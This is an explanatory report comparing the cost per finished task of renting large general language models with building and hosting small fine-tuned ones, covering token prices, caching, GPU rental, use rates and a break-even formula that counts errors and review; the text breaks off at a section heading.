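# Small specialised or large general language models: which costs less once errors and human review are counted

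## The two kinds of model and the full cost of a finished task

Many organisations now use language models for recurring paperwork, such as sorting incoming letters, copying figures out of invoices and drafting replies to customers. An organisation can rent a large general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or it can take a small model and train it further on examples of one job. The small model usually costs far less per document, but whether it costs less overall depends on how much the organisation spends on preparing it, how often each model makes mistakes, and how long people spend checking. The fair comparison is therefore the cost per finished task, meaning one letter sorted or one invoice processed, including any checking and correction.

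### Models, tokens and training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is to follow. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

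The likelihoods depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts over many examples to improve the predictions. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size, and it determines what hardware can run the model. At two bytes each, a common storage format, 7 billion parameters occupy 14 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary graphics processor. A trillion parameters would occupy 2,000 gigabytes, which an operator would have to spread over dozens of processors. A small model is one that runs on a single ordinary graphics processor or a personal device. In 2025 that usually meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters, though some studies count models of 24 to 32 billion as small. A large model is too big for that, and most users rent it.

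A prompt is the text that a user supplies to a model. It contains the document, instructions for handling it and often a few sample answers. A prompt does not change the model, so the organisation sends the same instructions, and pays for them, with every document. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training an existing model further on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct output. The organisation pays for fine-tuning before the first real task. A general model is one that a company sells for any task and that customers use without further training, giving instructions in the prompt. A specialised model has been trained further on examples from one domain or task.

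An organisation also has two ways to pay for running a model. If it rents, it sends each document to a provider and pays per million tokens, at one rate for input (the text supplied) and a higher one for output (the text generated). Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate working that the customer does not see. OpenAI bills these as output, and so warns that a lower price per token need not mean a lower total cost. If the organisation hosts, it runs the model on a processor it has bought or hires by the hour. It pays for idle time as well as busy time, so the cost per task depends on the use rate, the share of paid-for time in which the model is working. It also pays the staff who keep the system running.

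### Four options

Size and specialisation are separate choices, and together they give four options.

| | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | Rent by the token, write a prompt, start at once | Fine-tune through a provider that allows it, or on many processors |
| **Small** | Rent by the token at a fraction of the price, or host | Fine-tune, then usually host |

Most arguments compare a large general model with a small specialised one and leave out the small general model rented by the token, so they attribute to specialisation savings that come from size alone. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable general model, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20. (OpenAI does not list parameter counts, so treating Luna as a small model is an inference from its price.) A 1,500-word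 letter with a 150-word answer comes to about 2,000 tokens in and 200 out. Before any reasoning tokens, that costs 3 cents with Astra and about six-hundredths of a cent with Luna. An organisation that switches from Astra to Luna saves nearly all of that cost without labelling any examples. The savings from a specialised model therefore have to cover its preparation costs compared with Luna as well as with Astra.

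Specialised models rented by the token are becoming harder to get, at least from OpenAI. The company lists a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, 50% more than the ordinary version, plus $25 per million training tokens. But under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new training after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI withdraws their base model. New customers who want a specialised model must use another provider or host one themselves.

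### The dispute

Software agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks through other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that small models are "necessarily more economical" for the great majority of the work these agents give to language models. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), from the California Institute of Technology, advises organisations that automate meaningful human work to use the most powerful model available, because errors probably cost far more than running the model does.

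The two papers count different costs. Belcak and colleagues argue mainly from the cost of running and adapting a model, and they concede that the cost of keeping a privately hosted model busy and staffed varies from case to case. Zellinger and Thomson put a price on errors, but all six of their models were general and the smallest had 70 billion parameters, so their comparison left out fine-tuning and its fixed cost. Working out which kind of model costs less for a particular job takes a formula that includes all of these costs.

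### The cost of a finished task

The average cost of a finished task, T, is:

**T = F/N + c + sR + e[kW + (1 − k)L]**

F is the fixed cost of labels, training, engineering and upkeep, which does not depend on the number of tasks. N is the number of tasks the model handles over its life. A fixed cost of $50,000 adds 50 cents to each of 100,000 tasks but only 1 cent to each of 5 million. Replacing the model early lowers N, so it raises the fixed cost per task just as a low volume of tasks does.

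The run cost, c, is what the model itself costs per task, in token fees or hardware time.

The next term is the cost of reading, where s is the share of outputs that a person reads and R is the cost of reading one. The organisation pays R for every output read, right or wrong, because the reader cannot know beforehand which it is. If a checker who costs $36 an hour needs half a minute per output, R is 30 cents. Reading one output in five then adds an average of 6 cents per task, twice Astra's fee for the letter above. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop's *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* estimated human review time as well as accuracy when comparing a specialised model with general ones. Few comparisons of running costs attempt this.

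The last term covers errors. The error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. Review catches a share k of those errors, the catch rate, and each one caught costs W to correct. The rest reach the user or customer, and each of those costs L, which may come from a refund, a complaint or a lawsuit. The bracket is the average cost of one wrong output, or the price of error, P. If correcting an error costs $2, an escaped error costs $18, and review catches half of all errors, then P is 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $18, or $10.

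The catch rate applies to all errors, including those in outputs that nobody read. A checker who reads a random fifth of the outputs can find at most a fifth of the errors, however carefully they read. With k at 0.2, the same mistakes cost $14.80 each. To find half the errors by reading a fifth of the outputs, the organisation needs some way to tell which outputs are doubtful.

Zellinger and Thomson use a similar formula. For each request, they add the running cost to a price for any error, delay or abstention, where an abstention means that the system declines to answer and may pass the request to a person. Their price of error is a single figure, the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. Splitting it into W and L separates two remedies that are easy to confuse, because better checking lowers the price of each error while a better model lowers the number of errors.

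### The break-even test

Let G mark the general model and S the specialised one. Assume for the moment that the general model has no fixed cost and that an error costs the same whichever model makes it. The two bills are then:

T_G = c_G + s_G R + e_G P

T_S = F/N + c_S + s_S R + e_S P

The specialised model is cheaper when T_S is less than T_G. Moving everything except the fixed cost to one side gives:

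**F/N < (c_G − c_S) + (s_G − s_S)R + (e_G − e_S)P**

The specialised model costs less when its fixed cost per task is smaller than the sum of three terms: the saving in run cost, the drop in the share of outputs reviewed times the cost of reading one, and the drop in error rate times the cost of an error. Any of these terms can be negative. The last is often the largest, and it is negative when the specialised model makes more mistakes than the general one.

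The table below gives example figures for the letter-sorting job. The fees for the two rented models are calculated from OpenAI's prices. The other figures are invented for illustration, and every case assumes that P is $10 and that a reviewer reads a fifth of the outputs.

| Cost per task | Large general, rented | Small general, rented | Small specialised, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cost | $0.030 | $0.001 | $0.002 |
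| Reading | $0.060 | $0.060 | $0.060 |
| Errors | $0.500 (5% wrong) | $0.700 (7% wrong) | $0.400 (4% wrong) |
| Total before fixed cost | $0.590 | $0.761 | $0.462 |

The specialised model saves 2.8 cents a letter in run cost and 10 cents in errors compared with the large general model. At 12.8 cents a letter, a fixed cost of $50,000 takes about 390,000 letters to recover. If fine-tuning had only matched the large model's 5% error rate, the saving would be 2.8 cents and recovery would take about 1.8 million letters. If the specialised model's error rate were at least 0.28 percentage points higher than the large model's, the extra errors would cancel the saving in run cost, and no volume of letters would recover the fixed cost.

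The small general model becomes cheaper per task than the large one, despite its higher error rate, when the price of an error falls below about $1.50. At 20 cents an error, the specialised model is still the cheapest before fixed cost, but it beats the small general model by less than half a cent per task, so recovering the $50,000 fixed cost would take more than ten million letters. Reviewing an output for 30 cents is not worthwhile at that price either, because the review costs more than the error. Much of the disagreement between the two papers depends on what an error costs. When errors are cheap, run cost dominates, which supports Belcak and colleagues. When errors are expensive, Zellinger and Thomson's advice holds as long as the most powerful model is also the most accurate for the job, which fine-tuning a smaller model can change.

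A general model has fixed costs that the test leaves out, since someone must write the prompt, connect the model to other software and label enough examples to measure its error rate. Most of these fall on the specialised model too and cancel out, so F should count only the extra spending that specialisation requires. The test's other assumption, that P is the same for both models, is shakier. If an organisation trusts its specialised model more and checks it less, more errors escape and the price of each one rises. Each model then needs its own price of error, and the last term of the test becomes e_G P_G − e_S P_S. The higher price of the specialised model's errors can cancel an apparent saving in review time.

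### Delay, privacy and dependence on a supplier

The formula leaves out three things that sometimes settle the choice before any arithmetic begins.

An organisation can often treat delay as one more cost by multiplying the waiting time by a price per second. When Zellinger and Thomson did this at $10 a minute, the price of error at which slow reasoning models became worthwhile rose from under a dollar to at least $10. Providers also charge for speed. OpenAI charges double for its fast mode and half price for batch processing, which lowers c for work that can wait, such as overnight paperwork. When a customer is waiting for a reply, a model that cannot answer in time is ruled out, however accurate it is.

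Privacy requirements can raise the price of renting a model or rule out renting altogether. If a rule governs where data is processed, paying a surcharge may satisfy it. OpenAI adds 10% for eligible recent models when a customer needs data handled in a particular region, and Anthropic charges 1.1 times its normal rate for processing inside the United States. Regional requirements can also limit other options, since OpenAI does not offer fast mode for GPT-6 Astra to customers who need their data kept in the European Union. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for zero retention. If a law or client contract forbids documents to leave the building, the customer cannot rent a model and must choose one to host. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop list full control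 over data among the advantages of a model that runs on one processor.

An organisation that rents a general model can lose access to it, either with notice or suddenly. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, and it set an end date of 11 December 2026 for the version of GPT-5 dated August 2025, sixteen months earlier. Each withdrawal obliges customers to test a replacement and often to rewrite prompts, so the general model has a fixed cost too. Sudden loss is rarer. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that customers went without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos for 19 days in the summer of 2026, after the US Department of Commerce ordered a worldwide suspension on national security grounds. An organisation whose work cannot stop for that long needs a second supplier or a model on its own machines,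 and the cost of keeping that fallback ready is part of the cost of renting.

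## What a large general model costs to run

For a rented model, with prices per million tokens, the run cost c is:

**c = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000**

In October 2026, Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, one of its large models. At those rates, a job that needs 8,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per document costs 5.25 cents per document, with 4 cents for input and 1.25 cents for output.

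An output token costs five times as much as an input token here, but input makes up three-quarters of the fee because paperwork usually involves far more reading than writing. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. At $5 per million input tokens, submitting the paper costs 62.5 cents, before any charge for output.

Google, like OpenAI, bills reasoning tokens as output. If the model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before its 500-token answer, the output costs 6.25 cents and the whole call 10.25 cents, nearly double the 5.25 cents the call would cost without reasoning. An organisation cannot work out the number of reasoning tokens from the length of the document or the answer, so it has to run a sample of its own documents and read the token counts the provider returns with each response.

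### Instructions sent with every document

Each call to a general model has to include the instructions again. Suppose instructions and sample answers take up 6,000 of the 8,000 input tokens, and the document takes up the rest. The repeated text then costs 3 cents a call, or $30,000 over a million documents, which is more than half the fee. Fine-tuning can remove most of this expense, because a specialised model can work from a short prompt.

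Providers now discount repeated text so steeply that fine-tuning can save much less. Under prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the repeated text and reuses it on later calls. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the normal price each time a later call reads it. In the example, reading the instructions from the cache costs 0.3 cents instead of 3, which brings the cost of the whole call to 2.55 cents. Over a million documents, the most that fine-tuning could save on the repeated text falls from $30,000 to little more than $3,000. The newest models have deeper discounts, with cache reads costing 5% of the normal input price on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

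Caching saves money only when documents arrive close together. If one arrives every ten minutes, a five-minute cache expires before each new document, so every call incurs the storage surcharge and the cost of the example rises from 5.25 cents to 6. Longer storage costs more. Anthropic charges twice the normal input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges two and a half times the normal price for twelve hours on GPT-6.2 Astra. Either saves money once two later calls have read the stored text. The discount is most dependable at high volumes, where a specialised model's fixed cost per document is also lowest.

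### Batches, retries and tools

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all halve their input and output token prices for work submitted in batches, which lowers the cost in the example to 2.63 cents a document. Anthropic lets customers combine the batch and caching discounts, so if every call in a batch read the instructions from the cache, a document would cost 1.28 cents, about a quarter of the starting figure with the same model. OpenAI also gives 30% off if it can take up to two hours to finish the work, and 40% off if it can take up to eight.

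Retries add to the bill. A request that fails outright is usually free. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* limits charges to requests that return a success code, with an exception since 13 November 2026 for Gemini 4 answers that run past 32,000 tokens and then time out. A malformed answer, such as one that lacks a field the receiving software needs, costs the full fee because the request succeeded. If a share m of answers is malformed and the software resubmits each document until it gets a usable answer, the average document takes 1 ÷ (1 − m) calls. With m at 5%, the cost in the example rises from 5.25 to 5.53 cents. These failures cost little because software can detect them. The errors counted in the error rate e look like good answers, so a person has to read the answers to find them.

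Agents that use other software incur further charges. OpenAI and Anthropic each charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and also charge for the text a search returns as input tokens. Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request, which costs 3.3 cents at $5 per million. Anthropic also publishes an example bill for an hour of coding with Opus 5, using 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The total is 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for the session itself, and falls to 52.5 cents if 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache. Caching saves about a quarter here, compared with half in the document job, because output makes up more of the bill.

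### List prices in December 2026

The table gives standard prices per million tokens and the resulting fee for the example job, excluding reasoning tokens and discounts. The Gemini 4 rates come from Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*.

| Model | Input | Output | Example job | Price page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 8.4 cents | OpenAI, 21 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 8.4 cents | Anthropic, 21 Nov 2026 |
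| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 4.2 cents | Anthropic, 4 Oct 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | 4.2 cents | Google, Dec 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | 3.15 cents | Google, Dec 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 2.1 cents | OpenAI, 21 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | 2.1 cents | Anthropic, 4 Oct 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | 1.05 cents | Anthropic, 4 Oct 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.37 cents | Google, 11 Oct 2026 |
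| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.11 cents | OpenAI, 27 Sept 2026 |

Judging by price and marketing, the last three rows are the providers' small general models. Anthropic has since released a small model that costs on average around 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Luna's half-price rate had not changed by 21 November, so its standard price probably had not either.

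Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna for the same tokens. In the example, processing a million documents costs $84,000 with Astra and $1,050 with Luna.

Some prices are temporary. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 and $10 on Google Cloud until a promotion ended on 30 November. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, will rise from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50 on 1 January 2027. A budget for a job that will run for years should use the later rate. Large customers can get discounts, which Anthropic negotiates case by case.

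### Cost per task

Ranking models by token price can give the wrong order of cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, reports each model's cost per task alongside its score. Willison (2026) quotes its results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On the firm's Coding Agent Index, with both models at their maximum reasoning effort, Astra cost about the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 2 points higher, although Sol's token prices were $4 and $20. Astra also cost less than half as much per task as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with the same score and the same token prices. That difference must come from how many tokens each model used and how many of those came from the cache.

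The pattern was different outside coding. On the firm's general index, according to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol and cost roughly 75% more per task. At two and a half times the price, a 10% saving on tokens would make Astra 125% more expensive, not 75%. Astra may also have used less input, or the comparison may have used Sol's full price instead of the promotional rate of $4 and $20. Either way, OpenAI's claim that it trained Astra "to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries", and so at a lower cost per task, fits the coding result much better than the general one. Both tests ran the models at maximum effort, which few organisations would pay for on a task like sorting letters.

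Cost per task can also change when the token price doesn't. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash uses up to 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor.

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it generates more tokens, but the larger the price gap, the more extra tokens this takes. In the example job, GPT-6.2 Sol would have to generate 6,300 reasoning tokens per document to cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra generating none, which is possible on a hard document. GPT-6 Luna would have to generate about 166,000. So an organisation choosing between two large models needs to measure the cost per task, while token counts rarely affect the choice between a large model and a small one.

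### How prices have moved since 2025

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. In early October 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. In Anthropic's own benchmark results, the cheaper model scored higher on almost every test, including 42.5% against 31.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. A customer content with Fable 5.1's results could have had at least as much for 60% less per token. (Anthropic ran each model at its highest effort, so the saving per task may differ.)

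Small models have fallen in price even faster. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, three weeks after launch, to $0.20 and $1.20. OpenAI credited more efficient systems for serving the model, and Axios also pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese models with freely downloadable parameters. By late September the newer GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, about half as much as GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut and a tenth as much as it cost at launch. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software founder French-Owen (2026) reports that having models research his interests and build a personalised news page cost about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models and about 10 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. This was a single informal test, and he judged the results only "pretty decent".

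The price of the best model has followed no such trend. Anthropic's fell from $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1, its top model in the summer of 2025, to $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported a further 20% cut in November. OpenAI's rose from $4 and $20 for Sol to $10 and $50 for Astra, then fell to $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's best model has become more expensive since the spring. The example job costs 4.2 cents on Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 2.2 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for which Google charged $2 and $12. Customers had reason to want a better model. In March 2026, *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tested the leading models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. The agents answered only 34.1% of the questions on average, even with the bulletins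 supplied.

The price of a model can change greatly between versions sold under the same product name. In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash. From January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost 15 times as much for input and nearly 19 times as much for output. The newer model is far more capable, but an organisation gains nothing by paying more if the old one already handled its job well.

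The break-even test compares a specialised model with the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, which is also the one whose price has fallen fastest. Switching to a specialised model cannot save more in running costs than the general model costs to run. If GPT-5.6 Luna could handle the example job, the most a specialised model could save was about $11,000 per million documents at Luna's launch price in July 2026. With GPT-6 Luna, that maximum had fallen to $1,050 by the end of September, before subtracting the specialised model's own running costs.

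## What a small specialised model costs to build and run

An organisation has to build a specialised model and find hardware to run it on before the model saves any money. Most of the building cost is the time people spend preparing training examples, and very little is computing. Once the model is running, the cost per document depends mainly on whether enough documents arrive to keep the hardware busy.

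### Six steps from a general model to a specialised one

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* sets out six steps for replacing a large model with small ones: log the calls, clean the data, group the tasks, choose a model, fine-tune it and repeat. Belcak and colleagues wrote them for software agents, but they apply equally to paperwork.

To log the calls, the organisation stores every prompt it sends to the general model and every answer it gets back, encrypted and with restricted access. It had to process those documents anyway, so the only extra cost is an engineer's time to set up the logging. The time needed to collect enough examples can matter more. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb, which would take an organisation with 5,000 documents a month between two and twenty months to collect.

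Cleaning the training examples is the expensive step. Software can mask most names and health details, which a model might otherwise repeat to the wrong customer, but it cannot tell whether the general model's answers were right. Belcak and colleagues suggest considering whether the wider workflow succeeded, which helps when success is visible, as when a payment goes through. Otherwise a person has to check the answers. At the 30 cents assumed earlier for half a minute of checking, 10,000 answers cost $3,000 to check and 100,000 cost $30,000. If each check takes five minutes, the cost is ten times as high.

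Software groups the logged prompts into clusters of similar requests, and each cluster becomes a candidate for its own model. An organisation with one well-defined task can skip this step. To choose a model, an engineer shortlists a few by ability, licence terms and memory needs, then tests them on examples kept out of training.

Fine-tuning itself is cheap. Belcak and colleagues estimate that it takes a few hours on a graphics processor. NVIDIA's H100 data-centre processor rents for about $3.92 an hour, so even ten hours would cost less than $40, compared with $3,000 for 10,000 checked labels.

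### LoRA and distillation

Fine-tuning costs so little partly because of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million of them. LoRA trains two thin strips, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the grid. The strips hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original, so training needs far less memory. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the original parameters to 4 bits during training, so training can run on a smaller processor.

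One processor can hold a single base model and several add-ons. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested three add-ons, one each for customer support, technical drafting and structured data, on one copy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. An organisation with several small jobs can therefore share the hardware cost among them.

Distillation cuts the cost of labels by having a larger model label the organisation's documents instead of people, then training the small model to reproduce those labels. Labelling 10,000 documents with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.2 cents each, the fee for the example job in the previous section, costs $420, or $210 as a batch. The small model learns the large one's mistakes too, so people still need to check a sample to measure the error rate. Some suppliers' contracts also forbid distillation. *Confidence Is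 Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports that the agreement for Jev, a commercial service that picks answers from a list, bars customers from training an imitation on its output.

### Memory and storage

A model with 24 billion parameters takes 48 GB of memory at the common 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, 24 GB at 8 bits and 12 GB at 4 bits. Storing parameters at lower precision is called quantisation. At 4 bits, this model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB and leaves half the memory free.

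Quantisation can reduce accuracy. Knoop and Holtmann report that NVIDIA's 4-bit format processed 1.6 times as much text as 16-bit storage, used 41% less energy and lost 2–4% in quality. They chose their settings partly by rejecting any that lost more, so a careless choice could do worse. Even a small loss can outweigh the saving. If the error rate rises by 2 percentage points and each error costs $10, as in the letter-sorting example, the extra errors cost 20 cents a document, far more than the hardware.

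Each request also needs working memory, because the model keeps intermediate results for every token it reads or writes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, needs about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. In the example job, a specialised model can drop the 6,000 tokens of instructions, so a request includes only the 2,000-token document and the 500-token answer and takes about a third of a gigabyte. On a 24 GB card, the model's parameters take 16 GB at 16 bits, which leaves room for at most 24 requests at once. Storing the parameters at 4 bits reduces them to 4 GB and raises the limit to about 60.

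The operator also sets a maximum length for each request, and setting it higher than needed wastes memory. In an example from *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026), an 80 GB card running a 70-billion-parameter model holds about 16 requests at a limit of 64,000 tokens and 128 at 8,000. In the paper's traffic data, 80% of requests fitted within 2,000 tokens. An organisation that knows the length of its longest document can set the limit just above that length.

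Disk storage adds little to the cost. Ten full versions of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits take 160 GB, and LoRA adapters take far less. At about four characters per token, the logs of a million example documents with their answers take another 10 GB. If storage costs 5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing all of this costs $8.50 a month. Even at ten times that price, a month of storage would cost less than renting an H100 for a day.

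### The price of hardware

The table gives median rental prices in November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers. The last column is for a card that runs for all 730 hours of an average month.

| Card | Memory | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 24 GB | $0.48 | $350 |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | $0.72 | $526 |
| L40S (data centre) | 48 GB | $1.60 | $1,168 |
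| A100 (data centre) | 40 or 80 GB | $1.94 | $1,416 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB or more | $3.92 | $2,862 |

Prices vary widely around these medians. For the H200, a successor to the H100, Sarı found offers from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Customers who commit to a longer period pay a median of $3.26 an hour for an H100, and those who let the provider interrupt their rentals save about 46% on cards of this generation.

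The cost of renting GPUs to host a model has been rising. Sarı's median rent for the newest cards rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for the H100 as demand for AI services outran supply. Meanwhile, the price of the cheapest alternative, OpenAI's small general model, fell by about 90% over the summer of 2026.

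Buying a graphics card can cost less than renting one. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) prices an RTX 5090 at $2,000 and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, a card running at its full 575 watts all month uses about $63 of electricity, and buying it becomes cheaper than renting after a little over four months.

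Pan and colleagues also compared buying a card with paying the fees of large general models, and found that running models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on the card recovered the $2,000 in 0.3 to 3 months. Their calculation assumes that the card is busy all of every working day and that two-thirds of the tokens are output, which is more expensive than input. In the example job, output is only 6% of what is billed for a general model. The comparison also leaves out small general models. If the rented model is GPT-6 Luna, the same calculation gives a payback time of about eight years for the 24-billion-parameter model.

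Knoop and Holtmann compared consumer graphics cards with cheap rented models, and the cards broke even in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, about ten times the volume in Pan and colleagues' calculation. Knoop and Holtmann published in January 2026, before the price of Luna fell. Neither study included staff costs.

### The use rate

*From Hype to ROI* (2026) works out the bill for hosting as the number of cards multiplied by the hourly price and the hours. Dividing the hourly price of one card by the documents it actually processes in an hour gives the cost per task:

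**c = hourly price ÷ (tasks per hour at full speed × use rate)**

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured the speed of Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, with requests of 512 input and 256 output tokens. At full load it produced 6,238 output tokens a second, or about 24 answers a second. The example job has 3.9 times as much input per request and about twice as much output, so each document should take at most 3.9 times as long. That gives roughly 22,000 documents an hour, which the table rounds down to 20,000. Renting the H100 costs $3.92 an hour.

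| Use rate | Documents per month | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.6 million | 0.02 cents |
| 10% | 1.46 million | 0.2 cents |
| 1% | 146,000 | 2 cents |

GPT-6 Luna costs 0.105 cents for the same job with full instructions, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4.2 cents. At full use, the hosted model costs a fifth as much as Luna. At 10% use it costs nearly twice as much as Luna, and at 1% nineteen times as much, though still less than half the price of Opus 5.5. The hosted model is cheaper than Luna only above a use rate of about 19%, or 2.7 million documents a month. On run cost alone, it is cheaper than Opus 5.5 above about 68,000 documents a month.

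A smaller card lowers both thresholds. At 146,000 documents a month, one arrives every 18 seconds on average. An RTX 5090 can keep up, since Pan and colleagues report speeds of at least 150 tokens a second on it with much larger models. It would cost 0.36 cents per document, compared with 2 cents on the H100.

Patil measured how idle time affects cost on an H100 rented at $6.98 an hour. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second (about 4% utilisation), 79 cents at ten requests a second and 31 cents at full load. The $6.98 rate applies if another customer pays for the machine's second processor. An organisation that rents the whole machine pays double.

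The lowest of these prices was at full load, when half of the requests waited more than 2.5 seconds for their first word. At 25 requests a second, 99% of requests got a first word within 0.3 seconds, and the cost was 18% above the minimum. Overnight paperwork can be processed at full load, but a customer service assistant needs shorter waits.

Most specialised models stand idle most of the time. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three weeks of traffic to 89 models at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The median active model received no requests in 96% of the hours, and 83% of the models were active in fewer than a fifth of the hours. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,000 services at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, chosen for their low traffic. These services held about 4,000 cards, and some 3,000 of them served no real requests. The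 company kept those cards ready in case it needed to return to an older version or run a test.

A card that runs at full capacity for a 40-hour office week and sits idle the rest of the time has a use rate of 24%. Renting a card only when there is work avoids this, provided the work can wait. At 20,000 documents an hour, a day's intake of 5,000 takes fifteen minutes, so an organisation could process it in one rented hour for 0.08 cents a document. This is less than Luna's standard fee but more than its batch fee of 0.05 cents.

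This is harder when customers need an immediate answer, because a model takes time to load. Shi and colleagues measured more than four minutes to start a large model from nothing, and about four seconds if its parameters stayed in the computer's main memory. They estimated that a platform that started models in seconds could lend out up to 38% of the time on the cards that had traffic, compared with less than 8% if starting took four minutes.

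### The case for large shared services

Belcak and colleagues write that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The saving in money also depends on how busy each model's hardware is. If the small model needs a tenth of the computation but its hardware is busy a tenth as often, the cost advantage disappears. Against a shared service that keeps its cards 60% busy, a small model with a tenfold advantage must keep its own cards more than 6% busy to cost less, and one with a thirtyfold advantage more than 2%.

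A provider that serves thousands of customers can fill one customer's quiet hours with another's busy hours, which the owner of a single specialised model cannot do. The provider also spreads its engineers' salaries over all its customers, while an organisation that hosts its own model has to find and keep its own engineers. Belcak and colleagues raise this objection themselves, call it valid and say that "the jury is still out". They expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to weaken it.

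The software now exists, at least in prototype. The systems from Luo and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues both save money by letting many models share the same processors, so they benefit organisations with many models to run, usually cloud providers or very large companies. To get the same savings, an organisation with a single job would have to use a platform that hosts its specialised model and charges only for the time the model occupies a processor. A company with a dozen small jobs could get some of the savings by running a dozen LoRA add-ons on one card.

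Economies of scale also apply to small models. OpenAI can keep Luna's hardware busy just as it does Astra's, and Luna costs an eightieth as much per token. A customer who rents Luna benefits from both low computation and shared hardware. The 10-to-30-fold figure is therefore little help in deciding whether to host a specialised model when a small general one can already do the job.

### How many labels it takes to match a priced service

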